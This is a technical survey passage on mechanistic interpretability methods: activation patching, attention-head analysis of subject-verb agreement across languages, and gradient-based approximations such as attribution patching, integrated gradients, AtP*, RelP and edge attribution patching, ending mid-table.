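In a follow-up study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found two patterns in BERT-style models as well, which suggests that position is not the full explanation. These models predict the verb at its own masked slot, so information about number has to move there from the subject even in the simple structure. Mueller et al. leave open whether there are two mechanisms or one whose output the model uses differently depending on the sentence.

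### Which neurons the structures share

Two structures could have the same pattern of effects across layers while relying on different neurons. Finlayson and colleagues therefore took the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each structure and counted how many each pair of structures shared. Two random selections of this size would share about 5% of their neurons. If adjacent structures share many neurons with each other but few with the separated structures, that supports the claim of distinct mechanisms.

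The researchers compared the overlaps with a prediction based on grammar, in which two structures count as similar if they share features such as the distance between subject and verb, the presence of a relative clause and the grammatical number of the distractor. Both the predicted similarities and the overlaps ran from 0 to 100. The researchers added up the absolute differences between them over all pairs of structures, so a lower sum means a better match.

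| Model | Best-matching layer | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 24 | 443 |
| XLNet | 8 of 12 | 486 |
| Transformer-XL | 15 of 18 | 510 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps at layer 21 resembled the prediction, with grammatically closer structures sharing more neurons. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because layer 21 was the best match of all the layers. In the smallest GPT-2, the sum ranged from 510 in the best layer to 1,301 in the last, where the structures shared almost no neurons. The researchers had also increased the weight of distance in the prediction after a first version made agreement within a relative clause look too similar to agreement across one.

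The overlaps also fit a gradual scale of similarity better than two separate groups. In Transformer-XL, simple sentences shared more neurons with sentences that had a noun between subject and verb than with agreement within a relative clause, even though the subject and verb are adjacent in both simple sentences and the relative clause. XLNet had a similar layer pattern for every structure, which suggests one mechanism, but its structures shared fewer neurons than those in the other models.

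Mueller and colleagues ran controls on the 30 neurons with the largest effects in multilingual BERT and XGLM, a model that predicts the next word in many languages. Different agreement structures shared many of these neurons, but almost none also mattered for common word pairs such as "police officer" or plausible descriptions such as "red apple", so their effects were not just due to which words go together. However, when the researchers kept the grammar but used shorter, more common nouns and verbs, some of the top neurons changed, so part of the overlap may depend on vocabulary.

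### What patching one neuron at a time can miss

Replacing the whole vector of a layer's output changes m by 4.4. If the difference between "teacher" and "teachers" is spread evenly over all 1,024 coordinates of that vector, and the later layers respond linearly, replacing one coordinate changes m by only 0.004, or about 0.4% on the ratio scale. Each neuron would then look irrelevant, and the top 5% would be an arbitrary selection. Nothing about a layer's output favours its individual coordinates, so a representation of grammatical number could well be spread out to some degree.

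Vig and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for gender bias. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching each neuron separately added up to 4.0, whereas patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects, but much of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios, because even independent contributions multiply on that scale. An effect of 112.3 corresponds to a change of about 4.7 in the log difference, while the separate effects still add up to roughly 4.0, because small effects, such as those of most single neurons, are nearly the same on both scales. The comparison is approximate, since averages of ratios don't convert exactly into averages of logs.

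Patching neurons in groups avoids having to add up their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons by individual effect and patched more and more of them together. On the simple structure, they needed 17.5% of the neurons, about 4,500 of 25,600, to match the total effect. The effect peaked above the total effect when they patched 25%. Adding the remaining neurons reduced it because many of them weakly favoured the wrong verb. In English BERT, 1% of the neurons were enough to match the total effect.

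Patching neurons one at a time can also miss those that duplicate each other's effects, as in the OR case. Mueller cites evidence that models encode agreement redundantly, but notes that causes in neural networks usually add up, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested attention heads and found no consistent pattern. In GPT-2 small, similar numbers of effects were positive and negative, and for most structures they summed to nearly zero. The choice of what to patch may again matter. Vig and colleagues patched attention weights, which determine which tokens a head reads from but not what it copies. A head that attends equally to "teacher" and "teachers" and copies the noun's grammatical number would show no effect when only its attention weights are patched.

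### What later work kept

Marks and colleagues adapted the sentence pairs for their study of sparse features. They kept the simple structure, the prepositional phrase and both kinds of relative clause, but dropped the adverbs. These four structures have since become a standard benchmark. Marks and colleagues also found a similar division in Pythia-70M. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause overlapped substantially, but had less in common with the circuits for the two structures where the subject is next to the verb.

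More recent evidence casts doubt on a strict separation between the mechanisms for adjacent and separated subjects. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, found using only sentences with a prepositional phrase. On those sentences, replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. On simple sentences, the same replacement removed 67%, and patching in the circuit's activations from the opposite-number prompt moved the preference 78% of the way to that prompt's value. This model therefore uses many of the same components for agreement with adjacent and separated subjects. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, which the four-structure benchmark doesn't cover.

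## Attention heads and a number direction across languages

Replacing an attention head's entire output avoids the limits of patching single coordinates or attention weights. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used this method on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, to test whether the model chooses verbs the same way in English and Spanish.

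Their English pairs have a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", followed by "has" or "have". The distractor, "manager", stays singular. A Spanish pair is "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer") and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante", followed by "era" ("was") or "eran" ("were"). The researchers got the Spanish nouns and verbs from GPT-4 and dropped any that Gemma splits into several tokens. The Spanish pairs are less tightly controlled than the English ones because the article and the verb inside the relative clause change along with the noun.

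In the English example, the model runs on the plural prompt and receives values from the singular one. The plural prompt is therefore the clean prompt here, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà call it "corrupted" and call the singular prompt "clean".

### Tracing number by layer and position

At every layer and token position, the researchers replaced the whole residual stream vector with its value from the patch prompt and recorded the difference between the two verbs' logits. The results form a grid with one cell per patch.

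The setup determines the first and last rows of the grid for the English pair. Only the subject noun differs between the prompts, so before the first layer a patch at the noun closes the whole gap and a patch anywhere else has no effect. After the last layer, only the vector at the last token can affect the next word. The two middle rows in the table below are invented.

| Patched after | "executives" | "that" | "embarrassed" | "manager" |
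|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 8 | 80% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Layer 13 | 10% | 0% | 2% | 80% |
| Layer 17 (the last) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The real grid had this general shape. Patches at the subject noun had large effects in the early layers. In the middle layers, patches at "that" and at the verb of the relative clause also had some effect, so information about number had spread to those words. At layer 13 the effect moved to the last token, so an attention head must have carried the number information there. The effect also moved at layer 13 in Spanish.

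### From a layer to one head

The grid doesn't show which component put the information there, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched the attention output and the MLP output of each layer separately. At the last token, the attention output of layer 13 stood out. Further processing followed in the MLP layers, especially the one in layer 13.

They then patched each attention head at the last token. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect, followed by L17H4. L17H7 had a negative effect, so it works against the right verb. Each of these three heads had an effect of the same sign in Spanish. The results appear as colour maps, which show how the heads rank but only roughly how much of the gap L13H7 covers.

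L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun, as expected of a head that retrieves the subject's number. L13H7 spreads its attention over much of the sentence and may get the number from words between the subject and the verb, which already carry it by the middle layers. That would fit Lasri and colleagues' finding that much of the information about number in BERT reaches the verb through other words.

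### What the head writes

To see how the head's output leads to a verb, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured each component's direct contribution to the logits:

direct contribution = component's output · (unembedding of "has" − unembedding of "have")

Unlike patching, this measures only the component's direct path to the unembedding. Most of the direct contribution came from MLP layers 13 to 16. Neuron 2069 in layer 13 contributed roughly 0.6, which multiplies the odds of the right verb by about 1.8. The largest single-neuron contributions in layers 15 to 17 were roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

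Gemma's MLP layers compute each neuron as a product:

neuron = g(x · gate weights) × (x · input weights)

Here x is the vector that the MLP layer receives. The function g is close to zero when its input is negative, so the first factor acts as a gate, while the second can have either sign. Neuron 2069 raises "are" and "were" when it is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. But negative values also raise a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano".

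The dot product of L13H7's output with this neuron's input weights was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so the head pushes the neuron toward the verb that fits the subject. This is good evidence that the head and the neuron are connected, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't use path patching to measure how much of the head's effect passes through the neuron.

MLP layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English. Neuron 1138 in that layer has a gate that is closed for singular subjects and open for plural ones. When the gate is open, the neuron promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese, as some sparse features do in other models. So English and Spanish share the head that supplies the subject's number, but not all of the neurons that turn it into a verb form.

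### Testing the English direction on Spanish verbs

The next question was whether L13H7 represents number in the same way in both languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected the head's outputs on 50 English examples and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, PC1, clearly separated singular from plural subjects. They then ran the model on Spanish prompts and changed the head's output at the last token:

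new output = old output ± α × PC1

In one version of the experiment, the researchers set α so that the added vector was as long as the head's output. In another, they chose α using separate validation examples.

Adding the English direction made the model prefer the plural verb after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer the singular verb after plural ones. Other predictions mostly stayed the same. In one example, the ten most probable tokens included "era", "es" and "fue" ("was", "is" and another form of "was") before the change, and "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") after it, while common words such as "de" and "en" kept similar ranks. Several of these common words ranked above every verb both times, so neither verb the metric compared was the model's first choice.

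This intervention is called steering. Unlike in patching, the researcher chooses the size of the change, so the result doesn't show that the natural difference between singular and plural along PC1 would be enough to change the verb. Steering can also change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't test a random direction as a control, but general damage to the model is unlikely to have reversed the preference.

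Similar heads appear in two related models, L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction reversed the preference only after plural Spanish subjects. After singular subjects it only reduced the preference, which could also happen if steering damaged the model's processing. All three models come from one family, and English and Spanish are fairly closely related, so these results alone don't show how general the mechanism is.

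### Twenty-nine languages, head by head

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models: BLOOM 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. In the contrasts they tested, the verb changes with the subject in 24 languages, including Finnish, Hindi and Turkish, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between, because only "he", "she" and "it" take a special form.

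The prompts resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary text. Each one introduces the present-tense conjugation of a verb and then gives a pronoun, as in "Conjugación del verbo meter en presente: Yo". The researchers kept a verb only if its two forms differed in just the last token. For example, one model splits "meto" ("I put") into "met" and "o", and "metes" ("you put") into "met" and "es". The prompt includes "met", and the model has to choose the ending. The researchers also dropped prompts that the model got wrong, so the results only describe how it gets the ending right.

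For each contrast between two pronouns, Gidi and colleagues used 50 prompts in each direction and patched every attention head separately. Their main measure, minimal-pair recovery, is the normalised effect from the teacher example. The metric is the logit of the patch prompt's ending minus that of the clean prompt's ending, averaged over the prompts. (They also use "clean" and "corrupted" the other way round.) Averaging before dividing keeps a single pair with a tiny gap from dominating the result. A heat map shows the recovery scores for each model, with a row for each layer and a column for each head.

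### When both prompts take the same verb form

This measure doesn't work for Swedish, where "I speak" is "jag talar" and "he speaks" is "han talar". Both prompts have the same correct ending, so the metric subtracts a token's logit from itself. The result is zero in every run, and the normalised effect would be zero divided by zero.

For these cases, Gidi and colleagues measured the change in one logit:

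target-logit recovery = logit of the right ending with the head patched − the same logit on the clean prompt

Suppose the right ending has a logit of 14.0 after "jag" and 14.6 after "han". If patching one head into the run on "jag" raises the logit to 14.3, the score is 0.3. The head carries information about the pronoun that makes the ending more expected. This can't be a choice between verb forms, because the verb is the same after both pronouns. Gidi and colleagues therefore interpret such heads as supporting the prediction of the right form in context, and not necessarily as encoding agreement.

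This score, unlike a difference between two logits, also rises when a patch raises every logit equally, which changes no probability. Its advantage is that it works for all 29 languages and for both kinds of English contrast, between subjects that take the same verb form ("I" and "you") and subjects that take different ones ("I" and "he").

### How far the maps agree

To compare two languages, the researchers wrote each heat map as a list of numbers, took the absolute values and calculated the correlation between the two lists. They compared maps only within the same model, for the same pair of pronouns and the same patching direction. The table shows the average correlations between languages that conjugate, using the main measure.

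| Pronouns | Spanish forms of "speak" | Values from the second pronoun patched into the first | Values from the first pronoun patched into the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, you (singular) | hablo, hablas | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| I, he | hablo, habla | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| we, they | hablamos, hablan | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| he, they | habla, hablan | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The last row is closest to the teacher example because only number changes. The correlation averaged 0.59 overall, and at that level one language's map accounts for about a third of the variation in another's. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had nearly the same map and others had maps with little in common.

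Removing the signs may somewhat overstate the agreement, because a head that promotes the right ending in one language and opposes it in another counts as a match. The correlation also depends heavily on the few heads with large effects. Gidi and colleagues found a noisier pattern when they correlated the heads' ranks instead, which gives the many weak heads more influence.

With the single-logit measure, maps from two conjugating languages resembled each other much more than maps from a conjugating and a non-conjugating language did. English maps were more similar to those of conjugating languages when the contrast required "-s" on one of the verbs. This held in all six models, most clearly in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads across languages when the languages require the same grammatical operation.

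Noise could explain part of this result. When both prompts require the same ending, the logit of that ending may hardly differ between them, so patching has little to restore. A map of small, irregular effects would correlate weakly with any other map, which would also explain why the non-conjugating languages didn't have very similar maps among themselves. One could test this by splitting a language's prompts into halves and correlating the maps from each half. This would also show how close the average of 0.59 is to the highest correlation that noise allows.

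### How many heads a circuit needs

A heat map ranks heads but doesn't show how many of them the model needs to choose the right verb. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, tested this in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Africa ranked the heads by the effect of patching them, then went through them one at a time, adding each to a circuit if it improved the circuit's accuracy. Africa replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from randomly chosen prompts and left the MLP layers in place. The first circuit handled singular names, and Africa added more heads to it for each variation.

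| Prompts | Heads in the circuit | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name ("Alice") | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural subject ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All variations combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The 12-head circuit is weak evidence about agreement because every subject in that setting is singular. A circuit that always preferred "walks" to "walk" would score 100% without using number at all. With plural subjects, the enlarged circuit did barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. A circuit of 125 heads includes 87% of the model's heads, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

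Africa warns that adding heads one by one can miss those that help only in combination. The first 12 heads appear in every circuit because each search started with them. Circuit sizes are also hard to compare across studies. The Pythia-1B circuit of 18 neurons and one head includes MLP neurons in its count, while Africa left them active and did not count them.

The important heads are also at different depths. Africa's most influential head was in the last layer, whereas L13H7 is about three-quarters of the way through Gemma 2B. The prompts may be the reason. "Alice", like "The teacher", ends with the subject, so no head has to copy the subject's number from an earlier token. Africa also found that many late heads attend mostly to the first token whatever the grammar, and suggests that they may be unrelated to agreement.

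### Location and content

A heat map shows where replacing a head's output changes the verb, but not what that output represents. If patching a head's output from the "tú" prompt into the "yo" prompt favours "-es" over "-o", the head might carry grammatical person, the identity of the pronoun or the ending itself, all of which would produce the same score. Two languages can also have identical maps even if the head writes along a different direction in each. Differences between their maps may only mean that neighbouring heads do the same job.

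In the conjugating languages, the 20 heads with the largest effects gave on average 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the non-conjugating languages. For heads that were in the top 20 in two languages, Gidi and colleagues grouped each head's attention into three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else) and found an average similarity of 0.93 between the languages, though high values are easy to get with only three categories. The average profiles of the conjugating and non-conjugating groups have a similarity above 0.96 by both cosine similarity and correlation, but averages naturally resemble each other more than single heads do.

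A more direct test of shared content is to take a vector from one language and use it in another, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did with PC1. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, did something similar with 17 languages in XGLM-1.7B. For each language, Rahbar trained a classifier to distinguish sentences with correct agreement from those with an agreement error, then added the classifier's direction to the residual stream. Rahbar measured the log probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. Compared with random directions of the same size, a language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 on average, and a direction from another language raised it by 2.85. The cross-language figure is more relevant here. It may also be more reliable, because Rahbar fitted each language's own direction to all of that language's sentence pairs.

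The benefit didn't reliably decline with grammatical distance between the languages. The decline was not significant with the 17 languages as the units (p = 0.155), though it would have looked highly significant if all 272 ordered pairs of languages had been treated as independent (p = 0.0006). The many comparisons between heat maps aren't independent either, since they reuse the same 24 languages and six models.

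Rahbar's direction marks correct agreement rather than plural subjects, so the result supports a shared signal related to agreement, but not specifically a shared direction for number. Even that is uncertain, because the classifiers for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing on their own languages, yet their directions still helped more than random ones, on average, when Rahbar applied them to the other languages.

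## Estimating thousands of patches with gradients

Patching every attention head is feasible because there are few of them (144 in GPT-2 small). Smaller components are far more numerous, and each needs its own forward pass for each pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. This total counts each neuron separately at each token position.

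Sparse features require fewer patches than the size of the dictionaries suggests. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs at 19 places in Pythia-70M, which gives about 620,000 features per token. But patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect, and their residual stream SAEs average only 54 to 108 active features per token, depending on the layer. Even if "teacher" and "teachers" had no active features in common, patching each active residual stream feature at the noun would take only about 850 forward passes. That is feasible for a small model and a two-word prompt, but not for long prompts, hundreds of pairs and large models.

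### Attribution patching

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. If this rate stayed constant from the clean value to the patch value, the patched metric would be

m(clean prompt, with a set to its patch value) ≈ m(clean prompt) + gradient × (patch value − clean value)

Subtracting m(clean prompt) from both sides leaves an estimate of the indirect effect:

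estimated IE = gradient at the clean value × (patch value − clean value)

Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. If the activation is a vector, the multiplication is a dot product.

In the teacher example, patching the plural feature from 0 to 3 has an exact effect of +1.6. If the gradient at strength 0 is 0.4 (another invented number), the estimate is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, three quarters of the true effect.

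The advantage is that one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Backpropagation starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer toward the input. Training uses the same procedure to get gradients for the model's weights, whereas attribution patching uses the gradients for its activations. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the patch prompt and store all activations.
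2. Run it on the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run backpropagation from the metric on the clean prompt and store all gradients.

Each score then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. SAE features need no extra pass, because the gradient for a feature's strength is the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient for the whole activation vector.

Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, estimates how much compute it saves for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher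 could patch coarse components first and split up only the important ones.

Attribution patching can't reveal how components of a layer interact, because its estimates for the layer's neurons add up exactly to its estimate for the whole layer. True effects often don't add up this way.

Marks and colleagues average the signed estimates across prompt pairs, so effects of opposite sign cancel. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, which keeps components whose effect changes sign from pair to pair but also turns random errors of either sign into a positive score.

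### Curved metrics and integrated gradients

A straight-line estimate can miss an effect entirely when the metric curves. For example, if m(a) = a², patching a from its clean value of 0 to 1 changes the metric by 1² − 0² = 1. The gradient is 2a, which is 0 at the clean value, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0 and the component looks irrelevant. In the opposite direction, from 1 to 0, the gradient at the starting value is 2, so the estimate is −2, twice the true effect of −1.

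Some metrics cause the same failure for every component at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is 0 when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where all the gradients are zero. The difference between log P("are") and log P("is") does not have a minimum there.

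Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed the method to attribute a network's prediction to its inputs. Marks and colleagues apply it to internal activations, with ten points at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the way from the clean value to the patch value:

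estimated IE = average of the ten gradients × (patch value − clean value)

For a², the ten gradients are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The estimate is their average, 1.1. Other choices of points give slightly different results.

| Points where the gradient is taken | Average gradient | Estimate (true effect: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only (attribution patching) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
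| 0.0, 0.1, …, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ten-point estimate is too high because it includes the steep end of the curve and leaves out the flat end. With 100 points it would be 1.01. As the number of points grows, the average becomes an integral, and the integral of the gradient between two values is exactly the change in the metric. So for a single component, integrated gradients approach the result of the real patch.

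The extra accuracy takes more time because every point needs its own forward and backward pass. Marks and colleagues can process many features in parallel if none depends on another, but they have to process features in successive layers separately. The running time therefore grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model.

A researcher can save time by moving all the features of a layer toward their patch values together, but the scores then no longer estimate the effect of patching one feature alone. Suppose m = a × b, and both features go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect because the other is still 0. When both move together, the gradient for each equals the current value of the other, so the ten points give each feature a score of 0.55. Such scores could still be useful for finding features that work only in combination, as in the AND case.

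### Early layers and the residual stream

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 prompts with a relative clause between subject and verb. Attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features and error terms in Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients gave much closer estimates there, so Marks and colleagues used them for their main experiments.

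Nanda likewise found that attribution patching works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for whole residual stream vectors. Replacing a whole vector is a larger change, and linear approximations are usually less accurate for larger changes.

Normalisation can also make the gradient estimate wrong. Each layer first rescales the residual stream vector, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0), the patch vector is (0, 1), and the metric is the first coordinate after this division. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric's gradient at the clean vector is zero in both coordinates, because lengthening the vector slightly changes nothing after the division and tilting it very slightly barely changes the first coordinate. The estimated effect is therefore 0 instead of −1.

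Nanda's remedy, as Kramár and colleagues describe it, is to hold the divisor at its clean value during the backward pass. In the example, the divisor then stays at 1, so the gradient for the first coordinate is 1 and the estimate is the correct −1. Vectors at right angles are an extreme case, but Kramár and colleagues expect clean and patched vectors to have similar lengths and possibly quite different directions, and the remedy should help under those conditions.

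### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses many important components among the queries and keys of attention heads. A head converts its scores into weights with the softmax function, the same calculation that turns logits into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero.

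Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the noun's score is 6 higher than the other token's, so the noun's weight is 0.998. Patching a key lowers the difference from 6 to −2, and the weight falls to 0.119. The true change is −0.88, but the gradient at the clean value is about 0.0025, so the estimated change is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02.

Their correction recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model:

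estimated IE = change in attention weights × gradient for the attention weights

The attention weights in this formula are exact. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of +0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

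To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They call this GradDrop. In a six-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the negative effect gives an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other four gives 0.02. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 2.08 / 5 = 0.42. This is twice the true effect, but large enough for the component to stand out.

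In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons that attribution patching had ranked much too low. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if their direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its low rank.

The full method, AtP*, combines GradDrop with the correction for attention. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks included naming the country of a city, the task with two names, and choosing between "a" and "an", but not subject-verb agreement. Even plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages, so its success doesn't seem to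 depend on closely matched prompts.

The AtP* paper recommends AtP* for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, GradDrop helps less because cancellation often depends on the particular prompts. For many pairs, the paper suggests attribution patching with only the attention correction for the parts of attention heads, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the rules of the backward pass. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. That method divides the output among the inputs of each layer, with rules that aim to keep the total constant.

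In practice, much of this means treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the divisor in normalisation (as in Nanda's remedy) and the attention weights. Many models use an activation function that multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP treats this factor as a constant too. Where a layer multiplies two signals, as in a gated MLP layer, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

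Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patches on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

The figure of 0.006 applies to whole MLP outputs, which are coarser than single neurons or SAE features, so it doesn't conflict with Marks and colleagues' finding that attribution patching is accurate for most features. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, and would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true effect.

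Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested RelP on three of the four agreement structures, using the SAE features of Pythia-70M. The RelP circuits were about as faithful as circuits from ten-point integrated gradients and took much less compute to find. With neurons instead of features, the RelP circuits were somewhat more faithful. RelP is therefore a good substitute for integrated gradients when building circuits in this model, although similar faithfulness doesn't mean that each score is equally accurate.

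RelP still takes its coefficients from the clean run alone, so it can miss a neuron that is inactive there. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP treats this probability as a fixed coefficient. If a patch changes a neuron's input from −3 to +3, the neuron's output rises by 3.0, but the coefficient at −3 is 0.0013, so RelP estimates a rise of 0.008. The ordinary gradient gives −0.07, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients with ten points give about 3.3. RelP therefore cannot replace integrated gradients if an important neuron is off for "The teacher" and on for "The teachers".

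Gradients can give some effects exactly if parts of the model are held constant. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software for a method that uses transcoders, networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse features. The method fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors, so each feature's input is a linear function of earlier features. One backward pass then gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on that input. These effects are exact only for the fixed attention weights, and Hanna and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits often omit features whose importance comes from changing where a head attends.

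### Scoring the connections between components

A list of important components doesn't show which ones pass information to which. In edge attribution patching (EAP), Syed, Rager and Conmy score each connection from an earlier component to a later one:

estimated effect = (patch output − clean output of the earlier component) · gradient for the later component's input

Each later component receives the sum of all earlier outputs, so the same gradient can be used to score every connection into it. In edge attribution patching (EAP), Syed and colleagues sort the connections by absolute score and keep the highest k as the circuit. The older method, ACDC, removes one connection at a time and checks whether the metric stays close to its original value. Syed and colleagues report that EAP outperformed all existing methods for automatic circuit discovery, although it needs only two forward passes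 and one backward pass.

Overlap with a good circuit is a poor test of an estimate, because one missing connection can make a circuit much less faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares circuits for subject-verb agreement from EAP, from exact patching, and from EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients. At around 250 connections, the EAP circuit shared more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful than either. This was probably because it lacked the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, where Marks and colleagues also found underestimates. On the names task, an EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components that researchers had identified by hand had a faithfulness of 0%.

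A single gradient also seems less reliable in deeper models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the methods on Pythia models by transfer efficiency, a score for how well circuits carry over between groups of inputs. EAP's score fell from 62% in the model with 410 million parameters to 17% in the one with 1.4 billion, while EAP-IG scored 73% and 75%. In the larger model, the EAP-IG circuits shared few connections with those from ACDC, so a circuit can work well even if another method finds different connections.

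### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the prompts in the sample, and another sample could produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much each connection's score varies from one prompt pair to another in GPT-2 small, using tasks other than agreement. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean with exact patching and often exceeded the mean with EAP, so the gradient estimates add to the variation.

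Averaging removes much of this variation. With 100 independent pairs, the uncertainty of an average is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 5% of the mean for a typical exact score and 10% or more for an EAP score. Errors of that size don't matter for a strong connection, but they can change whether a connection near the cutoff is included in the circuit.

To measure the result, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 datasets at random from the original one, with repetition allowed, and searched for a circuit each time with EAP-IG. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

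Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

The average index for bootstrap samples was 0.56 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on agreement, the names task and the task with years. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. For newly generated datasets, the index was 0.79, or about 88% shared. This difference is odd, because new prompts should change a circuit at least as much as resampled ones. A bootstrap sample typically contains only about 63% of the distinct original pairs, and this loss of variety may partly explain the lower index.

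The choice of method also mattered. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with the median circuit for the task. The table shows the four variants that differ only in how they calculate the gradient.

| Gradient | Agreement | Years | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the clean prompt only (EAP) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Averaged between the two inputs (EAP-IG) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
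| Averaged between the two activations (EAP-IG) | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| At the clean and patch prompts only | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

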